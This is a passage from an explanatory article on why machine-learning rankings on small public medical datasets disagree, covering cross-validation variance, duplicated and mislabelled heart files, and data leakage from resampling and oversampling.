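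These figures help in judging published tables. Ratnasari and colleagues compared six algorithms on 297 complete Cleveland records, and naive Bayes, in first place, scored 13 points higher than AdaBoost, in last. If they tested each patient once, that gap is far larger than chance would produce among six equally accurate algorithms, and AdaBoost and k-NN probably did worse in that set-up. But the top four were within 3.7 points of each other, which is about what chance produces. The study is decent evidence for avoiding AdaBoost and k-NN on that dataset with those settings, but it doesn't reliably show which algorithm is best.

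The effect grows as researchers try more options. Varoquaux showed this with brain scans of a person looking at faces and places. He swapped the labels in every other session, so no classifier should have done better than 50%. He then tried almost 50 ordinary combinations of algorithm, feature selection and image smoothing. With all 12 sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%. With only four sessions, the best combination scored 71%. He suggests that changes in the person's attention may have contributed, along with sampling noise. Even so, a team that reported only its best combination would have published an accuracy of 71% on labels that carried no information.

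In most of the reviews of brain-imaging studies that Varoquaux combined, reported accuracy falls as sample size rises. He thinks noise combined with selective publication could explain this, although larger studies also tend to include more varied patients, who may be harder to classify.

### Why ten folds are not ten independent tests

Many papers that use ten-fold cross-validation report the spread of the ten scores as an error bar, usually their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{10}$. This calculation treats the scores as independent, but any two of the ten training sets share eight of their nine parts. Each patient is in one test set and in the training sets of the other nine folds, so an unusual patient can affect all ten scores.

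Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a correction. For $J$ random splits with $n_1$ training and $n_2$ test patients, they replace the factor $1/J$ in the variance of the average with

$$\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_2}{n_1}$$

With ten splits and a tenth of the patients in each test set, correcting for the overlap between training sets changes the variance multiplier from 0.1 to 1/10 + 1/9 = 0.211. The standard error grows by a factor of about 1.45, the square root of 2.11. A lead of 2.5 standard errors therefore shrinks to 1.7 and is no longer significant.

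The correction becomes more important when researchers repeat the splitting. With 100 splits, the ordinary standard error is 3.5 times too small by the same formula. Without the added term, researchers could make any difference significant by adding more splits, since $1/J$ shrinks towards zero while the number of patients stays the same. Nadeau and Bengio compared the two tests on 500 samples of 300 records each from a letter-recognition file. With repeated splits, the ordinary test raised false alarms far more often than the intended 10% of the time, while the corrected version stayed close to 10%.

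Nadeau and Bengio derived the factor of 1.45 for independent random splits, whose test sets partly overlap, and their approximation comes from that overlap. The test sets in ten-fold cross-validation don't overlap, so researchers who apply the correction there do so by analogy, and it can be too large or too small.

Could a cleverer formula get it exactly right? Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula can do so for every kind of data. Their argument is short. The variance of the cross-validated score depends on three unknowns: the variance $\sigma^2$ of one patient's test result, the covariance $\omega$ between two patients in the same fold, and the covariance $\gamma$ between two patients in different folds. With $n$ patients in folds of $m$, it is

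$$\frac{1}{n}\sigma^2 + \frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega + \frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma$$

Multiplying the observed test results in pairs and averaging the products gives estimates of $\sigma^2+\mu^2$, $\omega+\mu^2$ and $\gamma+\mu^2$, where $\mu$ is the unknown true error rate. Matching the variance requires weighting these three averages by $1/n$, $(m-1)/n$ and $(n-m)/n$, which add up to 1, but $\mu^2$ cancels only if the weights add up to 0, so no set of weights can do both. Repeating the cross-validation with new folds doesn't help, because it still uses the same patients.

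The size of the error depends on the algorithm. In simulations by Bengio and Grandvalet, ignoring the covariances caused little error in large samples if the algorithm produced nearly the same model each time. When they added outliers that made the model unstable, the covariances' contribution could be as large as the variance itself.

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, trace the missing part to training. Each patient affects the score both as a test case and by helping to train the classifiers that predict for everyone else, but the usual error estimate covers only the testing. They also found that Nadeau and Bengio's correction for random splits is correct to a first approximation only under a particular condition. In large samples, one way to meet it is to use an algorithm that trains by minimising the same score that the study reports. Medical comparisons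 often report accuracy or AUC for algorithms that minimise something else, so the correction could be too large or too small.

Cross-validation is still much better than a single holdout from the same file. O'Connell and Speiser show that fixed folds give a less variable score than the same number of random splits, because they test every patient equally often. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, measured the benefit of repeated random splits by calculating how much larger a single test set would need to be to give an equally steady score. For 200 splits in their simulations, this ranged from about 5 times larger for ridge regression, a simple linear method, to 15 times larger for a more erratic method. Their measure leaves out variation due to the choice of training patients, so it doesn't show the gain in total precision.

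They also found that using more splits helps to rank two algorithms correctly but doesn't help to prove that the ranking is correct. At their sample sizes, a significance test within a single cross-validation run often missed real differences, and adding splits didn't change that because the limit came from the number of patients.

### Randomness inside the algorithms

The algorithms are a source of chance, as well as the patients. Random forests depend on random draws, and neural networks start from random weights. A "seed", a number the researcher types in or leaves at its default, determines both.

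Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared sources of variation in results on five deep-learning tasks, including image classification and predicting whether a protein fragment binds to an immune molecule. They varied one source at a time and retrained 200 times for each. The choice of data caused the most variance. The random starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and tuning caused about as much as the starting weights. On the three classification tasks, the coin-toss formula came close to the variation observed from resampling the data, which suggests that the limited size of the test set explains most of it. The total variation was similar in size to the improvements that successive papers had reported on the same benchmarks.

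The proportions come from neural networks applied to images, text and molecules, so they may not carry over to decision trees applied to 303 heart patients. But with so few patients, the share due to the patients is unlikely to be lower.

In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) retrained neural networks 100 times on the same data, changing only the random seed. The overall scores hardly moved, but the risk estimates for individual patients varied about as much as they did when each run used new training data. Two runs of one algorithm can therefore disagree on some patients, just as two different algorithms do. When a ranking is based on one run of each algorithm, readers can't tell whether such disagreements come from the algorithms or the seeds.

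Averaging over many splits can change what a ranking measures. Eve and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict ratings from 3,000 restaurant and shop reviews. XLM-RoBERTa scored higher in roughly 70% to 85% of single splits, but it occasionally learned very little, and these failures pulled its average slightly below BERT's. A single split usually favours the algorithm that wins more often, even when the other has a higher mean over many splits. Both are valid ways to rank algorithms, but researchers rarely say which one they intend.

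### When more training data changes the winner

Which algorithm is better can depend on the number of training patients. So far, we have assumed that one algorithm is truly better and considered whether a study can detect it.

A learning curve plots an algorithm's true error against the size of its training set. Rigid algorithms, such as naive Bayes, have few quantities to estimate, so they get close to their lowest error quickly, but their assumptions limit how low that is. Flexible algorithms have high error at first because they fit chance patterns in a small sample, but with more data their error may fall below that of rigid ones. Suppose the error of algorithm A is 17% plus $200/m$ percentage points after training on $m$ patients, and that of algorithm B is 14% plus $1400/m$ points. The curves cross at 400 patients. With 242 training patients, the number in an 80% share of the Cleveland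 file, A is better by 2 points. With 1,000, B is better by almost 2. Two studies with training sets of different sizes could therefore rank A and B differently, even if neither study made a mistake or had an unlucky sample.

The best-known theory of such a crossing compares naive Bayes with logistic regression, two of the algorithms in these medical comparisons. It comes from Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan's *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2001). With unlimited data, logistic regression is at least as accurate, because it can fit the best weights, while naive Bayes has to use the weights that its independence assumption implies. But naive Bayes gets close to its own best accuracy with fewer patients. It estimates the frequencies for each feature separately, and under the paper's assumptions the number of patients it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.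 Logistic regression fits all its weights together and needs a number of patients roughly proportional to the number of features. So naive Bayes may lead on a small training set and lose its lead on a larger one. Ng and Jordan saw this on many of the 15 public datasets they tried, though on some, logistic regression never caught up within the data available.

Later work has made the result look less general. Jing-Hao Xue and Michael Titterington repeated and extended the experiments in 2008 and found that the two regimes didn't appear reliably. They thought the choice of model depends more on which model's assumptions fit the data. In 2023, Chenyu Zheng and colleagues extended the theory to problems with more than two classes and found the predicted pattern again, using features from large pretrained image models. The theory describes how the required sample sizes grow, but not where the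 curves cross on a given dataset. For heart data with 13 features, they could cross at 50 patients, at 5,000, or not at all.

The published heart results also don't show whether naive Bayes or logistic regression is better. Naive Bayes was ahead by 0.4 percentage points on the 297 complete Cleveland records, a difference of about one patient.

A more practical measure of training size is the number of events per variable. An event is a patient with the outcome (or without it, if that group is smaller), and the variables are the features the model may use. In *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014) simulated training sets of different sizes from three patient cohorts. Logistic regression reached a stable AUC at roughly 20 to 50 events per variable, while SVMs, neural networks and random forests were still unstable at 200. Random forest might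 overtake logistic regression with very large datasets, but the improvement in this study was minor.

All six of the common files are far below 200, and four are below 20:

| Dataset | Patients in the smaller class | Features | Events per variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland heart | 139 | 13 | 10.7 |
| WBC | 241 | 9 | 26.8 |
| WDBC | 212 | 30 | 7.1 |
| Ljubljana breast cancer | 85 | 9 | 9.4 |
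| Pima diabetes | 268 | 8 | 33.5 |
| UCI chronic kidney disease | 150 | 24 | 6.3 |

A training set with 80% of the patients lowers these figures by a fifth. The ratio is only a rough guide. As the full title of *Adequate sample size for developing prediction models* (2016) states, adequate size "is not simply related to events per variable". In the Wisconsin files, for example, the two classes are so easy to tell apart that most algorithms score above 95%, even at seven events per variable. Also, an algorithm that needs more data to become stable isn't necessarily worse on a small sample.

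More data can also erase a ranking without reversing it. Miller and Blume simulated patients with five features, two of them useless, and tested several versions of logistic regression and neural networks on 10,000 new cases. After training on 500 patients, the models' average accuracies ranged from 72.4% to 73.8%. A logistic regression with extra terms for curves and combinations of features had the lowest. After training on 5,000, all the averages were between 74.0% and 74.1%. A team with 500 patients would have found a real difference between the algorithms, but that difference would not have helped a hospital with 5,000 patients choose one.

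To find out whether training size explains a change of winner, researchers would have to train the same algorithms on random subsets of one large file and test them all on the same patients. The heart papers mostly compare different files. Mary and colleagues, for example, had different winners on their two heart files and attributed this partly to the number of records. Sample size could in principle change the winner if the algorithms' learning curves cross. But the winner's error rate was about 90% lower on the larger file, which has only a little over three times as many records. That is a large drop to expect from extra training data alone, so the contents of the larger file are worth checking.

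## What the shared medical datasets contain

The larger heart file that Mary and colleagues used has 1,025 rows but almost certainly only 302 patients. *Typical Angina, Reversed* (Pattabhi, 2026) compared a popular Kaggle file of that size with the original hospital records and found that every row describes a Cleveland patient, with each patient appearing 3.4 times on average. If Mary and colleagues downloaded this file, they gained no new patients, and the large fall in error probably came from testing on copies of the training data.

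The UCI heart data circulates in many versions, so two papers that cite it may have used different patients, different outcomes, or both.

### Versions of the heart data

The UCI archive has files from four sites, and the Cleveland file is the most used. *A Novel Approach for Cardiac Disease Prediction and Classification Using Intelligent Agents* (2010) gives the sizes of the others: 294 patients from Budapest, 200 from the veterans' hospital in Long Beach, California, and 123 from Switzerland. By its counts, 46% of the Cleveland patients had heart disease, compared with 36% in Budapest and 75% in Long Beach.

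The other three files also have large gaps. Asad, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction* that 40% to 95% of values are missing for important features such as cholesterol. When the files are pooled, the pattern of gaps can reveal which hospital a patient came from, and the odds of disease differ between hospitals. Asad and colleagues avoided this by using only Cleveland patients and dividing them into overlapping age groups to simulate four hospitals. They counted 293 complete Cleveland records, while most teams count 297.

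Researchers often use Statlog (Heart), a UCI file of 270 patients, as a second dataset. Pattabhi matched each of its rows to a different Cleveland patient with the same chest-pain code and outcome. *A Comparative Study for Predicting Heart Diseases Using Data Mining Classification Methods* (2017) tested five algorithms on both files, found that the decision tree came first on both, and emphasised how stable the ranking was. A stable ranking should be expected, because 270 of Cleveland's 303 patients are in both files.

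*Heart Disease Dataset (Comprehensive)* (Siddhartha, 2020) merges the four hospital files with Statlog, so most Cleveland patients appear in it twice. According to a page on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, the maker of a later Kaggle version removed 272 duplicates. Chandrasekhar and Peddakrishna used a pool of 1,190 records, which is the same size as Siddhartha's and also comes from five files. If Siddhartha's merged data were split at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, about 36% of the test rows would have a duplicate in the training set.

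| File | Rows | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Cleveland (UCI) | 303 | The original Cleveland patients |
| Statlog (Heart) | 270 | 270 of the same patients |
| Kaggle, smaller copy | 303 | Cleveland patients, outcome reversed |
| Kaggle, David Lapp's copy | 1,025 | 302 Cleveland patients, outcome reversed |
| Siddhartha's merge | 1,190 | Four hospital files plus Statlog |
| Kaggle, "Heart Failure Prediction" | 918 | The same merge without 272 duplicate rows |

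In the two reversed copies, an outcome of 1 means healthy, and many users don't notice. The original file has 139 patients with disease and 164 without. Three papers report 165 with disease and 138 without: *The Efficacy of Machine-Learning-Supported Smart System for Heart Disease Prediction* (Absar, Das and colleagues, 2022), *Analyzing the impact of feature selection methods on machine learning algorithms*, and *A comparative performance analysis of ensemble learning and regularized neural networks* (Mohiuddin, Hossain and Sayeed, 2026). These numbers would fit a copy that reverses the outcome, repeats one healthy patient and omits one sick patient. Mohiuddin and colleagues did find one pair of identical rows. They also found no missing values and concluded that they had a cleaned version of the UCI file.

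Reversing the outcome swaps sensitivity and specificity but hardly affects accuracy or AUC, because a classifier trained on reversed labels gives reversed answers. Absar and colleagues used a 303-row file, and their k-NN classifier seems to identify all 30 sick patients in the test set and misclassify one of the 16 healthy ones. If the outcome in their file is reversed, the classifier correctly identified all 30 healthy patients and missed one of the 16 sick ones. A ranking by sensitivity or F1 could therefore change even when the ranking by accuracy stays the same.

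### How duplicates change the order

If every patient appears in three rows and a team randomly sets aside 30% of the rows for testing, each test row has two copies elsewhere in the dataset. The chance that both copies are also in the test set is about 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. For the other 91% of test rows, the training data includes the same patient with the diagnosis attached. With four rows per patient, that share rises to 97%.

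Having copies of test patients' records in the training data helps some algorithms much more than others. For k-NN, the nearest neighbour of a copied test patient is the copy, at distance zero. A deep tree keeps branching until it classifies nearly every training patient correctly, and a copy follows the same branches to the same answer. Random forests and boosting can memorise in a similar way. Logistic regression and naive Bayes are too rigid to memorise individual patients, so they gain very little.

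Testing a classifier on duplicates of its training records is close to testing it on the training data, where memorising can raise accuracy considerably. In *Classification of Heart Disease Using K- Nearest Neighbor and Genetic Algorithm* (2015), k-NN reached 100% accuracy on the Statlog patients it had trained on, but only 73% to 81% in cross-validation.

Absar and colleagues ran the same four algorithms on a 303-row file and on the 1,025-row file:

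| Algorithm | 303 rows | 1,025 rows |
|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 97.8% | 100% |
| Random forest | 93.5% | 99.0% |
| AdaBoost | 91.3% | 96.1% |
| Decision tree | 71.7% | 100% |

The decision tree moves from last place to a tie for first. These figures come from the paper's tables; the abstract swaps the results for AdaBoost and the decision tree on the larger file. Absar and colleagues also used different settings and a different split for each file, and removed outliers only from the smaller one, which left 46 test patients. Those differences alone seem unlikely to explain the tree's rise from 33 correct answers out of 46 to 308 out of 308. k-NN is a less clear case because its score on the smaller file was already unusually high. On the larger file, it used ten neighbours weighted by distance, so an exact copy would outweigh the other neighbours.

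Duplicates would also explain why Ratnasari and colleagues and Rui reported nearly opposite rankings. Rui described the data as coming from four hospitals, and Absar and colleagues describe the 1,025-row file the same way. If Rui used that file, the results match what duplicates should produce, since random forest and boosting gained the most and naive Bayes and logistic regression gained nothing. k-NN reached only 87%, which also fits if it used an unweighted vote, because other neighbours can outnumber two or three copies.

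Near-perfect scores are rarer on files without the copies. *Detection of Heart Disease Using Binary Classification Machine Learning Model* compared five algorithms on Kaggle's "Heart Failure Prediction" file, and random forest did best, with 87.5% accuracy. Mohiuddin and colleagues, whose file had just one identical pair, tested 12 models with repeated cross-validation. CatBoost had the highest AUC, at 0.909, but this wasn't significantly better than logistic regression's 0.906. Removing the extra row barely changed the leading models' results. These studies used different patients and methods, so they don't measure the effect of duplicates exactly, but they make a score of 100% look very unlikely in a fair test.

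Duplicates also undermine significance tests. In a test set of 308 rows, McNemar's test would count the same patient several times, as if each row were new evidence. The set therefore provides less evidence for detecting moderate differences than 308 different patients would.

As early as 2021, Simmons reported duplicates and coding errors in several popular heart disease datasets in *Investigating Heart Disease Datasets and Building Predictive Models*, and concluded that they had weakened published models. By November 2026, users had downloaded Lapp's copy about 386,000 times.

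### A test on other hospitals that may not be one

A version mix-up also affects *Stronger Baseline Models* (Wolfrath, Wolfrath and colleagues, 2024), a study that set out to correct inflated claims. It re-examined a paper in which a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, had 96% accuracy on the Cleveland data. The study's own version of the transformer had 90% accuracy, against 87% for logistic regression. If the study kept the original paper's 10% test set, that three-point gap amounts to one patient in about 30.

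They then tested the same models on data from what they call non-Cleveland sites, and logistic regression came out ahead on most measures:

| Measure | Logistic regression | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74% | 70% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Sensitivity | 81% | 65% |
| Specificity | 64% | 79% |

Wolfrath and colleagues concluded that the transformer had mostly fitted noise or peculiarities of the Cleveland data. For the extra patients, they cite Lapp's 1,025-row copy, which they describe as Cleveland plus three more sites. But the extra rows in that file are duplicates of Cleveland patients, so it can't be used to test a model on new hospitals.

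The results don't look like a test on duplicates, though. Accuracy should have risen on copies of the training patients, but it fell by 13 points for logistic regression and 20 for the transformer. Lapp's reversed labels probably don't explain the drop, because models trained on the original labels and scored against the reversed ones should have had accuracy far below 50%. Wolfrath and colleagues also filled in missing values for this test, while Absar and colleagues found no missing values in the 1,025-row file. My best guess is that the citation is incorrect.

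The most likely explanation is that the paper used the real Budapest, Swiss and Long Beach files, which have missing values, but it doesn't say so clearly. Until someone confirms which files it used, the result is weak evidence that logistic regression transfers better to other hospitals. A clearer design is to train on three hospitals and test on the fourth, as Muzammal Hussain did in a 2026 leakage audit of the heart data.

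### Chest-pain labels in reverse

The original UCI files have their own problem, which apparently went unreported until November 2026. Angina is chest pain caused by too little blood reaching the heart. Doctors call it typical if it is behind the breastbone, comes on with exertion and goes away with rest. In the UCI Machine Learning Repository's documentation, chest-pain code 1 means typical angina, 2 atypical angina, 3 non-anginal pain and 4 asymptomatic, or no chest pain.

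If the chest pain codes are read as documented, 73% of the Cleveland patients without chest pain had heart disease, compared with 30% of those with typical angina. Cardiologists would expect the opposite. Pattabhi argues that the patients' codes are consistent but the documentation lists their meanings in reverse order, so code $x$ has the meaning documented for $5-x$.

For Cleveland, the evidence comes from a 1986 study by Robert Detrano and colleagues, which also had 303 patients. Its counts of patients by number of diseased vessels match the UCI file exactly. The study also published 16 percentages showing how common each type of chest pain was, broken down by sex and disease. None of the 16 matches the file under the documented labels, but 15 match under the reversed labels, and the last is a percentage that no whole number of patients could produce. None of the other 23 ways to assign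 the four labels matches more than nine.

Detrano and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression on age, sex and chest pain, with 1 for typical angina and 4 for no pain. Their constant was −2.29 and their chest-pain weight −1.10. When Pattabhi refitted the model with the stored codes, the constant was −7.77 and the weight +1.10. Reversing the codes reconciles the two:

$$-7.77 + 1.10x = -2.27 - 1.10(5-x)$$

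The remaining difference of 0.02 in the constant is due to rounding, and the refit with reversed codes gives exactly −2.29.

The other three sites provide a separate check, because their raw files record the three features of typical angina individually:

| Site | Code 4 ("asymptomatic"), all three features | Code 1 ("typical angina"), none of the features |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest | 118 of 123 | 10 of 11 |
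| Switzerland | 91 of 98 | 4 of 4 |
| Long Beach | 126 of 131 | 8 of 8 |

Together, the two checks are strong evidence that the labels are wrong. The error dates from March 1990 or earlier, because a version of the Cleveland file from that month already has the wrong labels written out as words.

To see how researchers had interpreted the variable, Pattabhi searched for papers that used these data with SHAP, a method for estimating how much each feature contributes to a prediction. He sampled 150 of them and could read 124. Of these, 32 said whether a named type of chest pain raised or lowered the risk, and 25 (78%) gave a direction inconsistent with the corrected labels. He attributes 22 of the 25 inconsistencies to the documentation. Nine of those 22 papers offered a medical explanation, including one from 2020 stating that "asymptomatic chest pain is actually the most severe out of the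 four types".

None of the 124 papers, which included Hussain's audit, identified the reversal. The 78% figure may be too high for the wider literature because the search only included papers containing the word "asymptomatic". Claude, Anthropic's AI model, classified the papers first. Pattabhi later classified 50 of them himself and agreed with Claude on 42.

The error has almost no effect on conventional classifiers. Pattabhi trained them on the Cleveland data with both codings. Logistic regression had the same AUC with either coding (0.903 with chest pain as a single number, 0.911 with a separate column for each type). For random forest and boosting, the AUC changed by at most 0.002. These algorithms use the codes only to separate groups of patients, and renaming the groups doesn't change who is in them. The error does affect language models, because they read the names. When three small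 language models received only a patient's age, sex and chest-pain type, the wrong labels lowered their AUC by 0.12 to 0.33.

So a classifier can score well on data that its makers have misunderstood, and decades of good scores did not reveal the error. The reversed labels also can't explain why the rankings disagree, because a change of 0.002 could swap two algorithms that are practically tied but couldn't move a decision tree from last place to first, as duplicates can.

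### Different questions in the breast cancer files

The breast cancer files differ in a more basic way because they cover different medical questions. WBC and WDBC are for diagnosis, which is fairly easy here because the features describe cells from the tumour, and malignant cells often look abnormal.

The Ljubljana file and a third Wisconsin file, the prognostic one (WPBC), record whether the cancer recurred. Recurrence depends partly on things the features don't capture, such as how well the treatment worked and whether undetected cancer cells had already spread. WPBC includes the same 30 cell measurements as WDBC, plus tumour size and the number of affected lymph nodes. But it has only 198 patients, 47 of whom had a recurrence, so there are about 1.5 events per variable. Always predicting "no recurrence" would be right 76% of the time. The file also records the time until recurrence or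 the last check-up, which nobody could know for a new patient.

An accuracy of 80% would therefore be poor on WDBC but respectable on WPBC. The ten Wisconsin comparisons listed earlier mostly or entirely concern diagnosis, so the SVM's good record there does not indicate how well it predicts recurrence.

### Zeros in the Pima data

In the Pima diabetes file, many missing values appear as zeros. Of the 768 patients, 374 have a zero for insulin, 227 for skin-fold thickness, 35 for blood pressure, 11 for body mass index and 5 for glucose. A living patient cannot have a blood pressure, body mass index or glucose level of zero.

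A team that leaves the zeros in treats them as real measurements. k-NN then treats two patients with missing insulin values as having the same insulin level, even if their true levels were far apart. The usual naive Bayes fits a bell curve to values that include a large spike at zero. A decision tree can handle the zeros more easily because a single cut-off separates them from the other values. Other teams replace the zeros with estimates or drop every patient who has one, which leaves 392 patients. Each choice gives the algorithms different data to learn from, and the file's name doesn't show which version a study used.

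## Re-analyses that change one step of the procedure

Two papers on the same disease usually differ in several ways at once, such as the version of the file, the cleaning, the split and the settings. When they rank different algorithms first, a reader can't tell which difference is responsible. A re-analysis avoids this problem by keeping the same records and algorithms and changing one step. That change can raise the scores, change the ranking, or do both. If the scores rise, the step inflates accuracy. If the ranking changes, the step could explain why papers disagree.

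Most of these re-analyses concern leakage, where a model is trained or tested using information that would not be available for a new patient.

### Three forms of leakage

The most common form of data leakage is preprocessing before the split. Researchers compute something from the whole table, such as the averages used to fill in missing values, and then set the test patients aside. The harm depends on whether the computation uses the diagnoses. An average cholesterol level reveals almost nothing about whether a test patient is sick. Choosing the features that best match the diagnosis in all patients is more dangerous, because some of those matches are coincidences that also hold in the test patients.

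A second form of leakage occurs when copies of a record appear in both the training and test sets, as in the 1,025-row heart file. The copies needn't be exact. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026), a paper on software for detecting leakage, describes a common variant in which some of a patient's measurements are in the training set and others are in the test set.

The third form is a predictor that results from the diagnosis. One published model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for high blood pressure. No way of splitting patients into training and test sets fixes this. In a small simulation by Korkmaz, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.54 on features that were mostly noise. Adding a column computed from each person's own outcomes raised the AUC to 0.92, even though all of each person's records were in the same fold.

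The blood-pressure example comes from the best-known survey of the problem, Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), which gathered reviews from 17 fields and counted 294 papers affected by leakage. Their 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had counted 329. They regard such totals as a lower bound, since most reviewers read only the papers and didn't check the code. Their running list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by mid-2024, according to Roth's *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026).

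Kapoor and Narayanan also re-analysed four papers on predicting civil wars, in which complex models such as random forest and AdaBoost seemed to beat logistic regression easily. Three of the papers had mishandled missing values, and the fourth used features that were proxies for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression. They had ranked higher because of leakage, which nobody could have discovered by reading the papers.

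### Resampling a breast cancer file nine times

In one breast cancer experiment, the ranking of classifiers changed step by step. *Analysis of Breast Cancer detection using different Machine learning techniques* reports accuracies for J48, naive Bayes and an SVM on the Ljubljana recurrence data. The researchers dropped incomplete records, grouped the values into ranges, and then applied Weka's "Resample" filter nine times in a row. The filter draws a new table of the same size from the old one, with replacement, so some patients appear more than once and others disappear. The researchers ran ten-fold cross-validation only after resampling.

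| Step | J48 | Naive Bayes | SVM (SMO) | Original patients left (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | **75.5%** | 71.7% | 69.6% | 100% |
| After cleaning | 74.8% | **75.5%** | 72.7% | 97% |
| Resampled once | 79.5% | 77.3% | **80.9%** | 61% |
| Twice | **81.7%** | 78.1% | 80.6% | 46% |
| 3 times | **87.4%** | 78.4% | 82.7% | 36% |
| 4 times | **92.1%** | 77.7% | 88.8% | 30% |
| 5 times | **95.7%** | 79.1% | 91.7% | 26% |
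| 6 times | **97.5%** | 79.9% | 95.7% | 23% |
| 7 times | **98.2%** | 76.6% | 95.3% | 20% |
| 8 times | **97.1%** | 79.5% | 96.0% | 18% |
| 9 times | **97.1%** | 86.3% | 96.8% | 17% |

The winner in the first four rows is J48, then naive Bayes, then the SVM, then J48 again. The SVM initially classified 199 cases correctly, below the majority-class baseline of 201 (70.3%), which comes from predicting "no recurrence" for everyone. By the end, its accuracy was 96.8%.

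The paper attributes the improvement to better balance between the classes. But balancing should take effect in the first round, and J48 gained another 18 points over the next five, while the number of copies kept growing.

The last column of the table comes from a short calculation. When the filter draws $n$ rows from a table of $n$, a given row appears once on average in the new table, and the number of copies roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. Let $s(k)$ be the chance that a row still has at least one copy after $k$ rounds. To survive $k+1$ rounds, at least one of its first-round copies must survive the remaining $k$. The number of copies that do so is again roughly Poisson, with mean $s(k)$, and such a count is zero with probability $e^{-s(k)}$. So

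$$s(k+1) = 1 - e^{-s(k)}, \qquad s(0) = 1$$

This gives 63% after one round, 47% after two and 17% after nine. The cleaned file had 278 records, so after nine rounds about 48 different patients remained, each with nearly six copies on average. The column is slightly lower because its figures are calculated from the original 286. By the same reasoning, about 59% of test rows have a copy in the training folds after one round, and about 97% do after nine. These figures are approximate because the researchers also set the filter to even out the classes, so it drew patients with a recurrence more often than the others.

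J48 can memorise copies, and it gained 22 points between cleaning and the ninth round. Naive Bayes gained only 4 points in the first eight rounds. The SVM gained 24, probably because Weka gives it a separate yes/no column for every category, and that many columns are enough to tell a few dozen patients apart. Copies therefore explain why naive Bayes fell so far behind.

They don't explain the early changes of winner nearly as well. The lead was two records after cleaning, four after the first round and three after the second, all too small to be significant under McNemar's test. J48's final lead over the SVM was one record. The paper's text also gives different figures for the cleaned file, with J48 and naive Bayes tied at 74.8%.

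On WBC, which the researchers resampled four times, naive Bayes ranked first after cleaning but last after resampling. But all three algorithms already scored above 95% before resampling, so the copies could raise their scores only slightly, and the final scores were within half a percentage point of each other.

### Artificial patients made before the split

Researchers often add records to the smaller class, a practice called oversampling. The simplest version repeats existing records. SMOTE, the most popular method, creates artificial patients by blending a real patient's values with those of a similar patient in the same class. Oversampling is legitimate if it uses only training patients. If researchers oversample before splitting the data, the training set contains artificial patients blended from test patients, and some test patients are artificial too.

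Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, demonstrated the effect on data that contained no pattern to learn. They generated 10,000 points with five random features and labelled a random 10% positive. A classifier had an AUC of 0.95 when they applied SMOTE before splitting the data, and 0.48 when they applied it afterwards.

They then examined a public set of 300 recordings of electrical activity in the uterus, 38 of them from pregnancies that ended in preterm birth. They rebuilt the methods of eleven studies that had reported near-perfect or at least very good predictions and that they suspected of oversampling too early. They could come close to the published scores only by making that mistake. Seven of the studies reported AUCs:

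| Algorithm and oversampling method | Published AUC | Rebuilt, oversampling before the split | Rebuilt, oversampling after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic discriminant analysis, ADASYN | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.624 |
| SVM, ADASYN | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.543 |
| AdaBoost, SMOTE | 0.986 | 0.961 | 0.574 |
| Random forest, SMOTE | 0.940 | 0.964 | 0.470 |
| Neural network, SMOTE | 0.940 | 0.956 | 0.507 |
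| SVM, SMOTE | 0.920 | 0.966 | 0.608 |
| Random forest, ADASYN | 0.888 | 0.917 | 0.519 |

(ADASYN is similar to SMOTE, and quadratic discriminant analysis fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class.) The scores fell by 36 to 49 points, which shows that the original studies were ranking methods that could barely predict preterm birth. The order also changed, with the SMOTE random forest falling from fourth to last between the two rebuilt columns. But the studies also used different features, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm. With only 38 preterm births, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 5 points, so most of the order in the last column could be due to chance.

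Oversampling did help a little when Vandewiele and colleagues applied it correctly, raising the AUC in all eleven rebuilt studies, by up to 11 points. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) later showed how to detect the error without rebuilding a study, by checking whether the published scores are possible with 38 positive and 262 negative records.

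Across more than 200 datasets, Roth found that oversampling inflated the AUC most when there were few records, by an average of 0.18 with 200 records and 0.07 with 2,000. SMOTE inflated it no less than repeating records did.

### Eighty-one analyses of one kidney file

In October 2026, Yang and Zhao published *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification*, a re-analysis of the UCI kidney file that separates several of these steps. They tried every combination of nine algorithms, three ways of handling missing values and three ways of preparing the features, for a total of 81 analyses. They set aside 120 of the 400 records and compared the analyses on the other 280 by five-fold cross-validation, repeated three times.

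Eight of the 81 tied for first place with perfect scores, and all eight had dropped every patient with a missing value. Because sick patients' records have far more gaps, this step keeps 77% of the healthy patients but only 17% of the sick ones. It reduces the 280 records to 112 and the share with kidney disease from 62.5% to 28%, and the patients who remain are easy to classify. The gaps are also informative, since two algorithms given only which values were missing reached AUCs of 0.85 and 0.88. A hospital that orders tests differently would have a different pattern of gaps.

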